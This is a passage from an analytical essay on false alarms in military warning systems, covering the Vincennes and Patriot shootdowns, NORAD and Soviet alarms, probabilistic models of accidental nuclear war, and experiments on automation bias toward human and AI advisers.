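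Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Crist thought the last one may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since Rogers heard about a descent only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided. The ship had announced its intention to fire about three minutes before it launched the missiles, which supports Crowe's view. But Rogers then held fire as the aircraft passed the 20-mile mark because it was emitting no military radar signals. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, so a correct report of a steady climb might have given Rogers a reason to hold off again.

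### Where the altitude was displayed

Rogers and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens that showed the position, course and identity of each aircraft. The screens could not show altitude in real time. It appeared on a small numerical readout at each console, which Rogers usually left to people better trained to read it.

The captain's chief air-defence adviser, Lieutenant Commander Lustig, did not check the readout in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that investigators faulted Lustig for passing information to the captain without adequately verifying it.

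Rogers had put his best air-defence officer in that seat, beside his own, for operations in the Gulf. This left an inexperienced officer as the ship's ordinary air-defence coordinator, and removed what should have been a second check on the operators' reports. In the last two minutes, the missile operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request permission to illuminate the target. The coordinator could not authorise it because he kept pressing the wrong buttons when prompted to select a weapon. He pressed the right one three seconds after Rogers turned the key.

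Fogarty judged that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Crowe agreed that the system had worked but recommended improving its displays. He wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he wanted the captain to have a way to separate crucial information from the rest. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns to argue that flaws in how the military acquires and develops software contribute to accidents usually blamed on other causes.

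The crew had time to find out that the aircraft was climbing, since reading the altitude would have taken a few seconds and Rogers had more than three minutes. But they did not suspect that they needed to check, and the gun battle and the closing range made a check less likely.

The crew's understanding did not improve once the pressure was off. At 07:19 the ship reported that it had shot down an F-14, and more than nine hours later its official account still described the aircraft as descending at 7,800 feet. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first public statement with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside the air corridor. The ship's tapes contained the correct figures, but analysts had to extract them.

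### March 2003: one minute to identify a Tornado

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator intervenes.

Early on 23 March 2003, Kuwait time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and killed both men in the aircraft.

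The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and the lack of a transponder reply. The criteria were very broad because they drew on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a jet descending to land could meet them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq actually had.

The crew did look for other evidence by querying the Tornado's transponder. They got no answer, probably because a power failure had disabled it without triggering a cockpit warning. They could query the encrypted mode but not the simpler one that every coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes for it. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Loading them might not have changed anything, though, since a transponder without power would presumably have failed in both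 modes.

The battery also had no direct link to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

The board found that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. But to the crew, a missile seemed to be heading for a target right beside them. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had spent little of that training on false alarms.

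### April 2003: "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before a Patriot fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

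On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but he either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

The missile used its own seeker to look for the target as it approached. With no ballistic missile there, it found and destroyed an F/A-18. The Register (2004) identifies the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Nobody had classified his aircraft as a missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew at the time what they had hit.

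Hawley gives no figure for how long the crew had. More time might not have helped, because the tactical director did not realise he was deciding whether to fire. He needed to know what mode the batteries were in, which had nothing to do with the track on the display.

Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because, in its view, he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight and argues that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

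### What training had taught the crews

Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Hawley thinks near-complete automation was reasonable for Safeguard, because in a nuclear war people would accept a very high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks. When the Army introduced it in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode.

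In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which were too fast for an operator to handle each step. The Army gained great confidence in the system and then reduced its crews' training and experience. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automated command and control, and tried unsuccessfully to persuade the developers of Patriot and its training to be cautious.

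After 2003 a general asked the laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at this kind of work. Operators who only monitor a machine gradually lose track of the situation and take longer to step in when something goes wrong. They also need to understand the machine better than someone who controls it by hand, because they have to recognise when it is wrong.

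Patriot crews had trained largely through what the Army's own inquiry called "rote drills". The drills taught them to carry out procedures correctly but did not prepare them for situations the procedures didn't cover. Hawley concludes that a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one, even if somebody is sitting at the console. This would be an example of automation bias, which psychologists have also studied in the laboratory.

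Hawley had warned about these problems for years, so he might be inclined to see the shootdowns as proof, but the British board independently criticised the training, and other reviewers found similar faults. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reported that the board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise".

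Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements. That matches Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, which reported that Patriots had apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Two in 11 is an alarming share of engagements, but it does not measure how often crews misjudged a track, because nobody has published how many tracks they examined and correctly left alone.

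After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught operators how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not much longer and that the same kinds of mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### What nuclear duty officers had that these crews lacked

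Checking data straight from the sensors could expose the false displays of November 1979 and June 1980 because there were no missiles. The Vincennes's radar had detected a real aircraft, so a second radar would have shown the same one. An independent sensor could have exposed the false track in April 2003, but the Defense Science Board found that the Army could not combine Patriot's radar data with that of other sensors. The Tornado case is more like the Norwegian rocket of 1995. In both, radar had detected a real object, and further tracking would probably have shown that it was harmless.

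The Vincennes consulted a higher command, but the staff on the flagship had no usable live data from the ship, so they could not check the claim that the aircraft was an F-14. They agreed to the shot on condition that Rogers first warn the aircraft. A second command post is a useful check only if it has information the first lacks, as in June 1980, when SAC could ask NORAD, which had its own data.

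There were also fewer steps between suspicion and firing. SAC could start its bombers' engines and shut them down again. Rogers could issue warnings and illuminate the aircraft with radar, but after that he could only fire. The Patriot commanders tried to add a reversible step by keeping the launchers on standby. But they left the system in automatic mode, so it fired when the launchers were made ready.

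Waiting was also much more dangerous for these crews. Rogers believed his defences would become less effective inside ten nautical miles, and Iranian aircraft could carry missiles with a range of up to 13 nautical miles. After the attack on the Stark, new rules had allowed captains to respond to a threat without first being shot at. Rogers's own crew might die if he wrongly held his fire, whereas firing wrongly would kill other people. A nuclear duty officer could not save himself by declaring an attack, so he did not have this reason to favour believing the warning.

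Finally, Rogers was already in a battle and both Patriot units were in a war, so they had reason to expect an attack. All the nuclear alarms came when the two countries were at peace with each other, and American officers had seen years of routine detections come to nothing. If a false alarm came during a war between nuclear powers, the officers on duty would be much more ready to believe it, and some of the sensors they needed to contradict it might already be lost.

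## Whether safeguards or luck prevented disaster, and what the odds were

None of the false alarms led to a launch, but people who have studied them disagree about why. American officials credited overlapping sensors and the officers who read them. Critics answered that the alarms came at fortunate moments and had details that made them easy to disbelieve. The outcome alone cannot settle the argument, because either safeguards or luck could have prevented a nuclear war. The details of the alarms are better evidence, and some fairly simple arithmetic also helps.

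### The case for the safeguards

Brown made the official case for the safeguards to Carter in the November 1979 memo that Odom passed on. He argued that the system corrects errors "before they cascade in a dangerous way", because warning data travelled by separate routes and officers could overrule a computer. Brzezinski told the president in a covering note that Brown considered the system vindicated.

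The best numbers for this view are in Marsh (1985), *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis by an American naval lieutenant that reproduces NORAD's yearly counts. From 1977 to 1983, duty officers held 999 display conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, but there were only six Threat Assessment Conferences and no Missile Attack Conferences. Marsh also points out that a different computer system controls missile launches, so a false display cannot launch a missile by itself.

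Marsh goes too far in claiming that the sensor site had no sign of a launch in any of the six cases. The Mount Hebo radar itself raised the October 1979 alarm, and in March 1980 the sensors had detected real missiles. But officers dealt with those two alarms as well.

Later sceptics reached similar conclusions from longer lists of incidents. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He found that the people in charge had been prudent, with rare exceptions, and rejected luck as the explanation. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which would mean that every alarm from 1979 onwards fell well short of a real threat. Podvig's 2025 review of Soviet and Russian incidents leans towards the same view of the Petrov alarm.

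The 999 conferences show that officers were good at dismissing the ambiguous detections they saw two or three times a week. They are much weaker evidence of how well officers judged alarms that looked like a mass attack, because there were only a handful, and no evidence of how the same officers would have judged such an alarm during a war.

### Sagan and the normal accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He described these systems as complex, meaning that failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can fail and connections that nobody fully understands.

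Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He tested it against a more hopeful school, which held that organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they have backups, train hard and learn from their mistakes. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit Perrow's theory well, because in both cases the false attack came from a precaution against failure. The simulated attack of November 1979 came from software for testing the warning computers, and the false missiles of June 1980 appeared in filler messages sent only to check that the lines were working.

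According to the National Security Archive, Sagan saw the alarms as symptoms of more serious faults in the design of parts of the command system. He thought officials avoided admitting this by blaming a cheap chip or an employee with the wrong tape, and that they had convinced themselves the system was foolproof. He also argued that if relations with Moscow had been very tense, jumpier officers might have responded to the same alarms by launching the bombers or doing something more drastic.

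His complaint about design is hard to dispute given the line checks of June 1980. His complaint about learning is only half right, because NORAD did get a separate test facility after November 1979 and kept its fighters on the ground the following June. But these changes addressed the November alarm, and the next one came from a different part of the same system. The word "foolproof" is a little unfair to Brown, who warned Carter to expect another false alert, though Brown had also assured the president that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action.

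Perrow's theory predicts repeated false alarms and needless alerts, and both occurred. It is less helpful for judging whether a false alarm could have started a war, because the coupling varied along the chain. The coupling was tight between SAC's display and the bomber crews, but much looser between the display and the missiles. An accidental war would have needed tight coupling all the way to the missiles. Launch on warning would create roughly that, because it would leave so little time for anyone to intervene.

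### What luck would mean

In 2014, Chatham House published a study of close calls by a group that included the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas. The group concluded from declassified documents, testimony and interviews that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol.

Pelopidas calls an outcome lucky if the measures meant to control the weapons did not produce it, or if a failure of those measures helped to avert disaster. By that definition, an officer who dismisses a false alarm by comparing two displays, as he was trained to, is not lucky. Petrov is the usual example of someone who was lucky, though it is doubtful that he disobeyed anyone. It was more clearly lucky that Petrov, who had been debugging the software, was on duty because a colleague was ill.

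One way to apply the idea is to change a detail nobody controlled and ask whether the alarm would still have ended well. Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, does this for June 1980. He accepts that the checks on the system are pretty good but asks what would have happened if sensors had detected a real Soviet test launch during the alarm. The Soviet Union was then testing 50 to 60 missiles a year, so if the tests came at random times, the chance of one starting in any given half-hour was about 0.3 percent. The coincidence was therefore unlikely for any single alarm, and even if it had happened, officers might have recognised the launch as a test.

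Political timing mattered more. The American alarms came when Washington was not expecting an attack, and no safeguard had ensured that. Wright quotes William Perry, a former secretary of defence, who wondered what would have happened if the alarms had come during the Cuban missile crisis or a war in the Middle East.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

If the evidence stays the same, demanding more of it before believing a warning makes people less likely to believe a false alarm but more likely to ignore a real attack. Marsh writes that nobody can make one mistake less likely without making the other more likely, but better equipment can reduce both. For example, NORAD removed a source of false alarms when it took the missile counts out of its line checks, and this didn't make any real attack harder to detect.

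How much proof to demand depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of failing to act in a real attack. Acting makes sense when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Starting bomber engines on a false alarm wastes some fuel and frightens the crews, while failing to start them in a real attack means losing the bombers. If losing the bombers is 999 times as bad, a 0.1 percent probability of attack is enough to justify starting the engines. SAC's old rule of alerting its crews on any indication follows from an imbalance like this. Launching missiles on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. If that is 99 times as bad as losing the missiles in their silos, a president should be 99 percent sure of an attack before launching.

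The formula also shows why Odom wanted forces that could survive an attack. If enough submarines can retaliate later, failing to launch at once does less harm, so *M* falls and the president can demand more proof. Planners who believed that the silos held most of the country's useful weapons would set *M* higher and accept weaker proof.

### Petrov's odds

Bayes' theorem shows how far each piece of evidence should change someone's mind. The new odds that the attack is real equal the previous odds multiplied by the chance of seeing the evidence in a real attack and divided by the chance of seeing it in a false alarm.

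Petrov said he thought the chances that the warning was real were 50-50, which is surprisingly high for a single warning from a new satellite system. Suppose an officer in 1983 put the chance of an American attack that year at 1 percent and expected Oko to produce one false attack warning a year. He should then have given any such warning about a 1 percent chance of being real. To reach even odds, he would have had to expect a false warning only about once a century. Petrov did tell TIME, in a remark quoted by Chatham House, "We built the system to rule out the possibility of false alarms", and someone who believed that would find an alarm very frightening.

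The table starts from his 50-50 and adds the evidence he mentioned. The percentages in the two middle columns are invented to show the method.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it in a real attack | Chance of seeing it in a false alarm | Probability of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning itself | | | 50% |
| Only five missiles | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| No flame on the monitors | 30% | 90% | 3% |
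| No radar detection by minute 5 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| No radar detection by minute 20 | 5% | 100% | 0.2% |

At minute 5, radar silence is equally likely with or without an attack, so it doesn't change the odds. By minute 20 it is the strongest evidence in the table, but Petrov had made his report long before then.

The result depends heavily on the small number of missiles reported. If the computer had reported hundreds, that report might have been nine times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm. It would then have raised the probability of attack from 50 to 90 percent, and the empty monitors would have lowered it only to 75 percent. An equally careful officer with the same faulty satellite would have had good reason to report an attack. If the radars had still detected nothing at minute 20, the probability would have fallen to about 13 percent, but by then a leader who intended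 to launch on warning would have had little time left.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, and here they aren't, because operators could miss five flames more easily than five hundred. If they had a 60 percent chance of missing a real attack that small, the empty monitors would lower the probability of an attack only from 9 to about 6 percent.

### When a second sensor adds little

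The same problem limits dual phenomenology. Marsh calculated how often two kinds of sensor would give false alarms together by chance. She took a rate of one false alarm a year from the six Threat Assessment Conferences, and assumed that alarms arrive at random and that launching missiles takes three minutes. In a 30-minute ICBM attack, a second false alarm would have to start within 27 minutes of the first. A year has 525,600 minutes, so this should happen about once every 19,500 years (525,600 / 27). For a 12-minute SLBM flight, the window is nine minutes and the expected wait is 58,400 years. If a president would fire on one kind of sensor alone, the wait could be as short as a year.

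Marsh called her long waits lower bounds because she had counted any two false alarms, including two from the same kind of sensor. But her calculation also assumes that the alarms are independent, and if they aren't, the waits she calculated are too long. If one false alarm in a hundred had a cause that affected both sources of data, such as a fault in the computer that combines them, a double alarm would occur about once a century, nearly 200 times as often as in Marsh's ICBM case.

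Her SLBM figure oddly implies that shorter flights make accidental war less likely, because they leave less time for a second false alarm to arrive. Her calculation does not include the fact that they also leave less time to find out that the first alarm is false.

NORAD's rules made it harder to get independent confirmation of an attack during a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, cite Bruce Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave satellites, radars and strategic intelligence equal weight, and that any two were enough for high confidence. If intelligence already pointed to an attack, a false alarm from a single sensor could therefore be enough. Blair also wrote that in a nuclear crisis NORAD would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

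It is reasonable to give intelligence some weight when judging an alarm. If the chance of a Soviet attack in an ordinary year was 0.1 percent, and two false alarms a year reached a Threat Assessment Conference, as they did from 1978 to 1980, about one such alarm in 2,000 would be real. In a 30-day crisis with a 10 percent chance of attack, officers would expect 0.16 false alarms at the same rate, so an alarm would have a 38 percent chance of being real. The display could be identical in both cases, which supports Sagan's point that the safeguards relied on calm politics. But 38 percent is far below high confidence, and a rule that counted the crisis as a second sensor would obscure that difference.

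### When an alarm outlasts the window

The time limits can be treated in the same way. Suppose that officers have the same chance of resolving an alarm in any minute, however long it has already lasted. Resolution times then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. If the mean resolution time is *m* and the decision window is *T*, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when the window closes is

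*e*^(−*T*/*m*)

Barrett and colleagues use the same formula. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 possibly threatening detections in 18 months, or 98 a year. Multiplying 98 by the formula's result gives the expected number of unresolved alarms a year.

| Window | Mean of 1 minute | Mean of 2 minutes | Mean of 3.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.66 | 8 | 23 |
| 10 minutes | 0.004 | 0.66 | 5.6 |
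| 20 minutes | 0.0000002 | 0.004 | 0.3 |

With a ten-minute window, if officers took one minute on average to understand an alarm, one would outlast the window about once in 225 years. If they took two minutes on average, this would happen about twice every three years. Halving the window to five minutes and keeping the mean at one would have the same effect, because only the ratio of the window, *T*, to the mean, *m*, matters.

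These numbers count unresolved alarms, not launches. For an unresolved alarm to cause a war, someone would still have to take it to the president, who would have to believe it and choose to fire without waiting for an explosion. The calculation also measures time from the first detection, gives every alarm the same window, and treats the alarms as independent and equally hard to resolve.

That last assumption is wrong. If every alarm had a mean resolution time of one minute, an alarm lasting 15 minutes or more should occur about once in 33,000 years. The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted at least that long, and it fell within the same 18 months. A mean of 3.5 minutes for every alarm would make such an alarm plausible, but it would also imply that several alarms a year outlast a ten-minute window. More likely, most alarms were easy to resolve and a few were very hard.

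Suppose 98 percent of the alarms take an average of one minute to resolve and 2 percent take 15. The hard ones would come about twice a year, the rate of Threat Assessment Conferences from 1978 to 1980. With a ten-minute window, about one alarm a year would go unresolved, almost always a hard one. Doubling the window to 20 minutes would only halve that number, whereas going from five minutes to ten cuts the number of unresolved easy alarms by a factor of almost 150. Extra minutes therefore help most with the alarms that officers already understand fairly quickly. Halving the time needed to resolve the hard ones would also halve the number left unresolved, and a display of outgoing messages like the one NORAD installed after June 1980 could help even more with a fault like the chip's.

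The *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett and colleagues' article lists the decision times they used, which came from earlier work. If the United States waited for both kinds of sensor, the most likely decision time was about 15 minutes for an ICBM attack and effectively zero for an SLBM attack. For Russia the figures were 11 minutes and zero. When the decision time *T* is zero, every alarm lasts longer than the time available, however well officers understand it or however fast they think.

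### Published estimates

Researchers began modeling accidental nuclear war soon after the American alarms. In one model by Bernard Bereanu, as Marsh describes it, the warning and launch systems on both sides trigger one another automatically, so a single false alarm can set off the whole chain. Marsh objected that people evaluate the data at every step.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott modelled the warning and launch sequence in *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986), using NORAD's data on false alarms. They concluded that there would be almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real one unless a government adopted launch on warning, which they thought both superpowers expected to do in a serious crisis. They estimated that, under launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack about half the time.

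The formula for unresolved alarms shows roughly what a figure like that requires. NORAD held 186 conferences on possible threats in 1981, or about 15 per 30 days. For an even chance that at least one goes unresolved in a 30-day crisis, each needs a 4.5 percent chance of lasting longer than the decision window. That is the case when the window is about three times the mean resolution time, for example when the window is ten minutes and the mean is a little over three. Those values are not extreme. The step from an unresolved alarm to an attack is harder to justify. Marsh criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for making retaliation automatic once an alarm had lasted too long, and for counting as false alarms hundreds of conferences that NORAD handled routinely.

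Wallace defended a similar step in a 1986 interview with Peace Magazine. He said that a person with only a minute to decide would follow pre-programmed responses and perform no better than a computer. The crew's decision to shoot at the Tornado in 2003 supports his claim, but in November 1979, officers with a second source of data found good reasons to doubt the display in about a minute.

The 2013 model by Barrett and colleagues covers more of the chain. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a launch on a false warning. In calm periods, a false alarm had to reach a Threat Assessment Conference, rise to a Missile Attack Conference and persuade a leader to fire. In a crisis, a display conference that stayed unresolved too long could also start the sequence. They then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges:

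| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days |
| Display conferences on possible threats | 43 to 255 a year, from the 1977–83 counts |
| Threat Assessment Conferences | None or two a year |
| Mean resolution time | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 |
| Chance that a leader fires after a Missile Attack Conference | Average of one third in calm periods, one half in a crisis |

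Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance of inadvertent nuclear war at a mean of 2 percent and a median of 0.9 percent. Ninety percent of their results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the mean fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent. They advised readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single value.

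The last row of inputs is especially doubtful. Barrett and colleagues had no case of a leader firing on a false alarm, so they started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* cases without a launch, this method gives an average probability of 1 / (*n* + 2). For calm periods they counted one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives one third. If Podvig is right that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin, that case disappears and the average rises to one half. Evidence that the best-known Russian scare was less serious would thus raise the estimated chance of a leader launching on a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues noticed a related effect. Fewer false alarms in the model meant fewer examples of alarms that stopped short of the top level, so each remaining alarm looked more likely to reach it.

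The comparisons between policies are more useful, because such distortions affect both policies being compared. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. If both kept their forces at lower alert half the time, it fell to 0.5 percent. Moving the submarines lengthens the decision window, but neither measure shortens the time people need to understand an alarm, and the published results do not include one that does.

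Other estimates are of a similar size. According to Barrett and colleagues, Martin Hellman, who argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* for borrowing methods from nuclear power and spaceflight, put the chance of deterrence failing from all causes at about 1 percent a year. Because Hellman's figure also covers deliberate war, it should be larger than Barrett and colleagues' estimate, so the agreement between them is less reassuring than it seems.

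### What a record without war can prove

Barrett and colleagues checked their result against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, which passed without an inadvertent war. A statistical test on that record rejects annual risks above 8 percent, but few lower ones. The chance of getting through 37 years without such a war is 47 percent at an annual risk of 2 percent, 72 percent at 0.9 percent, and 99 percent at 0.02 percent. The record therefore fits both the view that safeguards prevented war and the view that luck did.

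Survivorship bias may also make the record less informative than the test assumes. If an inadvertent nuclear war would kill everyone, anyone able to look back would find a clean record however high the risk had been, so the record could not be used to estimate that risk. A real nuclear war would probably leave people able to study it, so the bias is only partial, but it still makes the past look safer than it was.

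Close calls offer more data, but Bennett argues that the known cases are a biased and incomplete set because classified ones are missing, and that a better list could help set a lower limit on the risk. To help distinguish luck from safeguards, the list would have to record how far each alarm went and what stopped it, because officials can count a case as a success while critics count it as a failure. No such records are public for most Soviet alarms, and according to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD has released no figures on its false alarms since the mid-1980s. Their model therefore had to use conference counts that were already 30 years old.

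## Experiments on trusting machines, and rules for AI in nuclear command

Large false alarms are rare, and nobody can rerun one with a longer decision window or a clearer display, so researchers have put volunteers into simulated crises. Most of these experiments test either a president's choice or an operator's trust in a machine, and none reproduces a whole warning centre.

### President for eight minutes

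Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation called *The Nuclear Biscuit*, after the card that carries the president's codes. A volunteer puts on a headset, takes the oath as president and learns that missiles are heading for the United States. The volunteer receives three retaliatory options and must decide before the attack destroys the American ICBMs in their silos.

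In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, Riles gives the time to decide as about seven minutes. A newspaper report quoted by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS) describes a 15-minute window, which may include the briefing. Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington.

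According to Riles, two-thirds of the participants launched nuclear weapons, even after being warned of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. Kütt had earlier given a higher estimate, saying in ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*, a journalist's account of trying the simulation, that the great majority of participants so far had picked one of the three options. The two estimates may cover different groups, or they may differ in how they count people who invented their own response, as the journalist did when he rejected all three options and ordered a strike that would go ahead only after the first missiles had landed.

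Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of what participants did in *Nuclear Biscuit* and of the interviews afterwards, but their public description of the data gives no sample size. Weiner concludes that people in a crisis fall back on learned language and institutional habits, and protect military assets instead of human lives. The transcripts could support that reading, but they are less useful for separating the effect of time from the effect of understanding. The public descriptions mention no comparison group that had an hour to decide, and some of the two-thirds might have launched even with that much time.

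The simulation also starts after a warning centre would have finished its work. Volunteers cannot look at a satellite feed or telephone a radar site, so when they are warned about false alarms, they can worry about the possibility but have no way to check it. A real president would be in much the same position, so the study is more informative about decisions in the White House than about those at NORAD.

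Weiner later tested a simpler influence on the decision. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment in which some people saw only a list of nuclear strikes and others saw the same list with "don't launch" added. More people declined to launch when the list included that choice, and adding it would take no time away from a president's decision. Many of those who switched would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths, which suggests they wanted to refuse but had not thought of it.

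*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a related effect among 2,957 Americans who considered a hypothetical ground war with Iran. Some people who opposed a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians came to support it once they saw it beside a strike that would kill 2 million. The survey involved no missile warning, time limit or machine, so it bears on false alarms only indirectly, but a president with a few minutes to decide would also be choosing from a list of options that someone else had written.

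### Seven seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias more directly. They recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and asked them to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

After five practice rounds with no time limit, participants saw ten aircraft with some or all of their identifying features hidden, and had ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds an assistant then offered an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the assistant as a human analyst or an AI, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was correct.

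People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the assistant was described as extensively tested, they switched most often after advice from a human, but when it was described as still in training, they switched more often after advice from an AI. Their background in AI also affected how often they switched, though the relationship was not linear. The table gives the estimated chance that someone would switch after advice from an AI.

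| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew nothing about AI were wary of it, people with some background relied on it most, and those with the most background were more selective. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

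Switching can make sense, however. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to want help. If the assistant disagreed with them about half the time, and few people switched after it agreed with them, then they switched in nearly half of all disagreements. It is reasonable for someone who is guessing to switch that often, though it would be alarming in an expert.

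The experiment also cannot separate the effect of having less time from the effect of understanding the image less well. People switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and a more obscured image, and they always came last. Horowitz and Kahn did not set out to test time pressure, because they considered it well established that people rely more on automation when they are short of time.

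The task resembles a Patriot crew's problem more than a nuclear duty officer's, because it requires identifying one object as friend or enemy in a few seconds. An officer at NORAD had colleagues, other sensors and years of practice, and usually had minutes to decide.

### Cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tried to find out whether officers behave differently from the public. In May 2025 they gave the same aircraft task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 took part, for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

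The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public and judged more accurately when to trust the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues think military education and teaching about AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. However, the public had answered by mid-2023 and the cadets answered two years later, after chatbots had made AI familiar to almost everyone. If familiarity changes how people respond to advice, as the first study found, some of the difference may be unrelated to West Point.

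Kahn and colleagues also warn about the opposite error, algorithm aversion, where people reject a machine's output even when it is the better guide. As an example, they write that the crew of the Vincennes rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of a civilian airliner. Fogarty's investigation doesn't quite support this. The crew ignored good altitude data, but an operator had labelled the aircraft a presumed enemy from the start, so they had no correct identification to reject.

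### An AI that recommends a strike

An undergraduate thesis tested a situation much closer to Petrov's. Its 113 participants worked through five simulated crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 warning indicators and had a minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI trained on military data.

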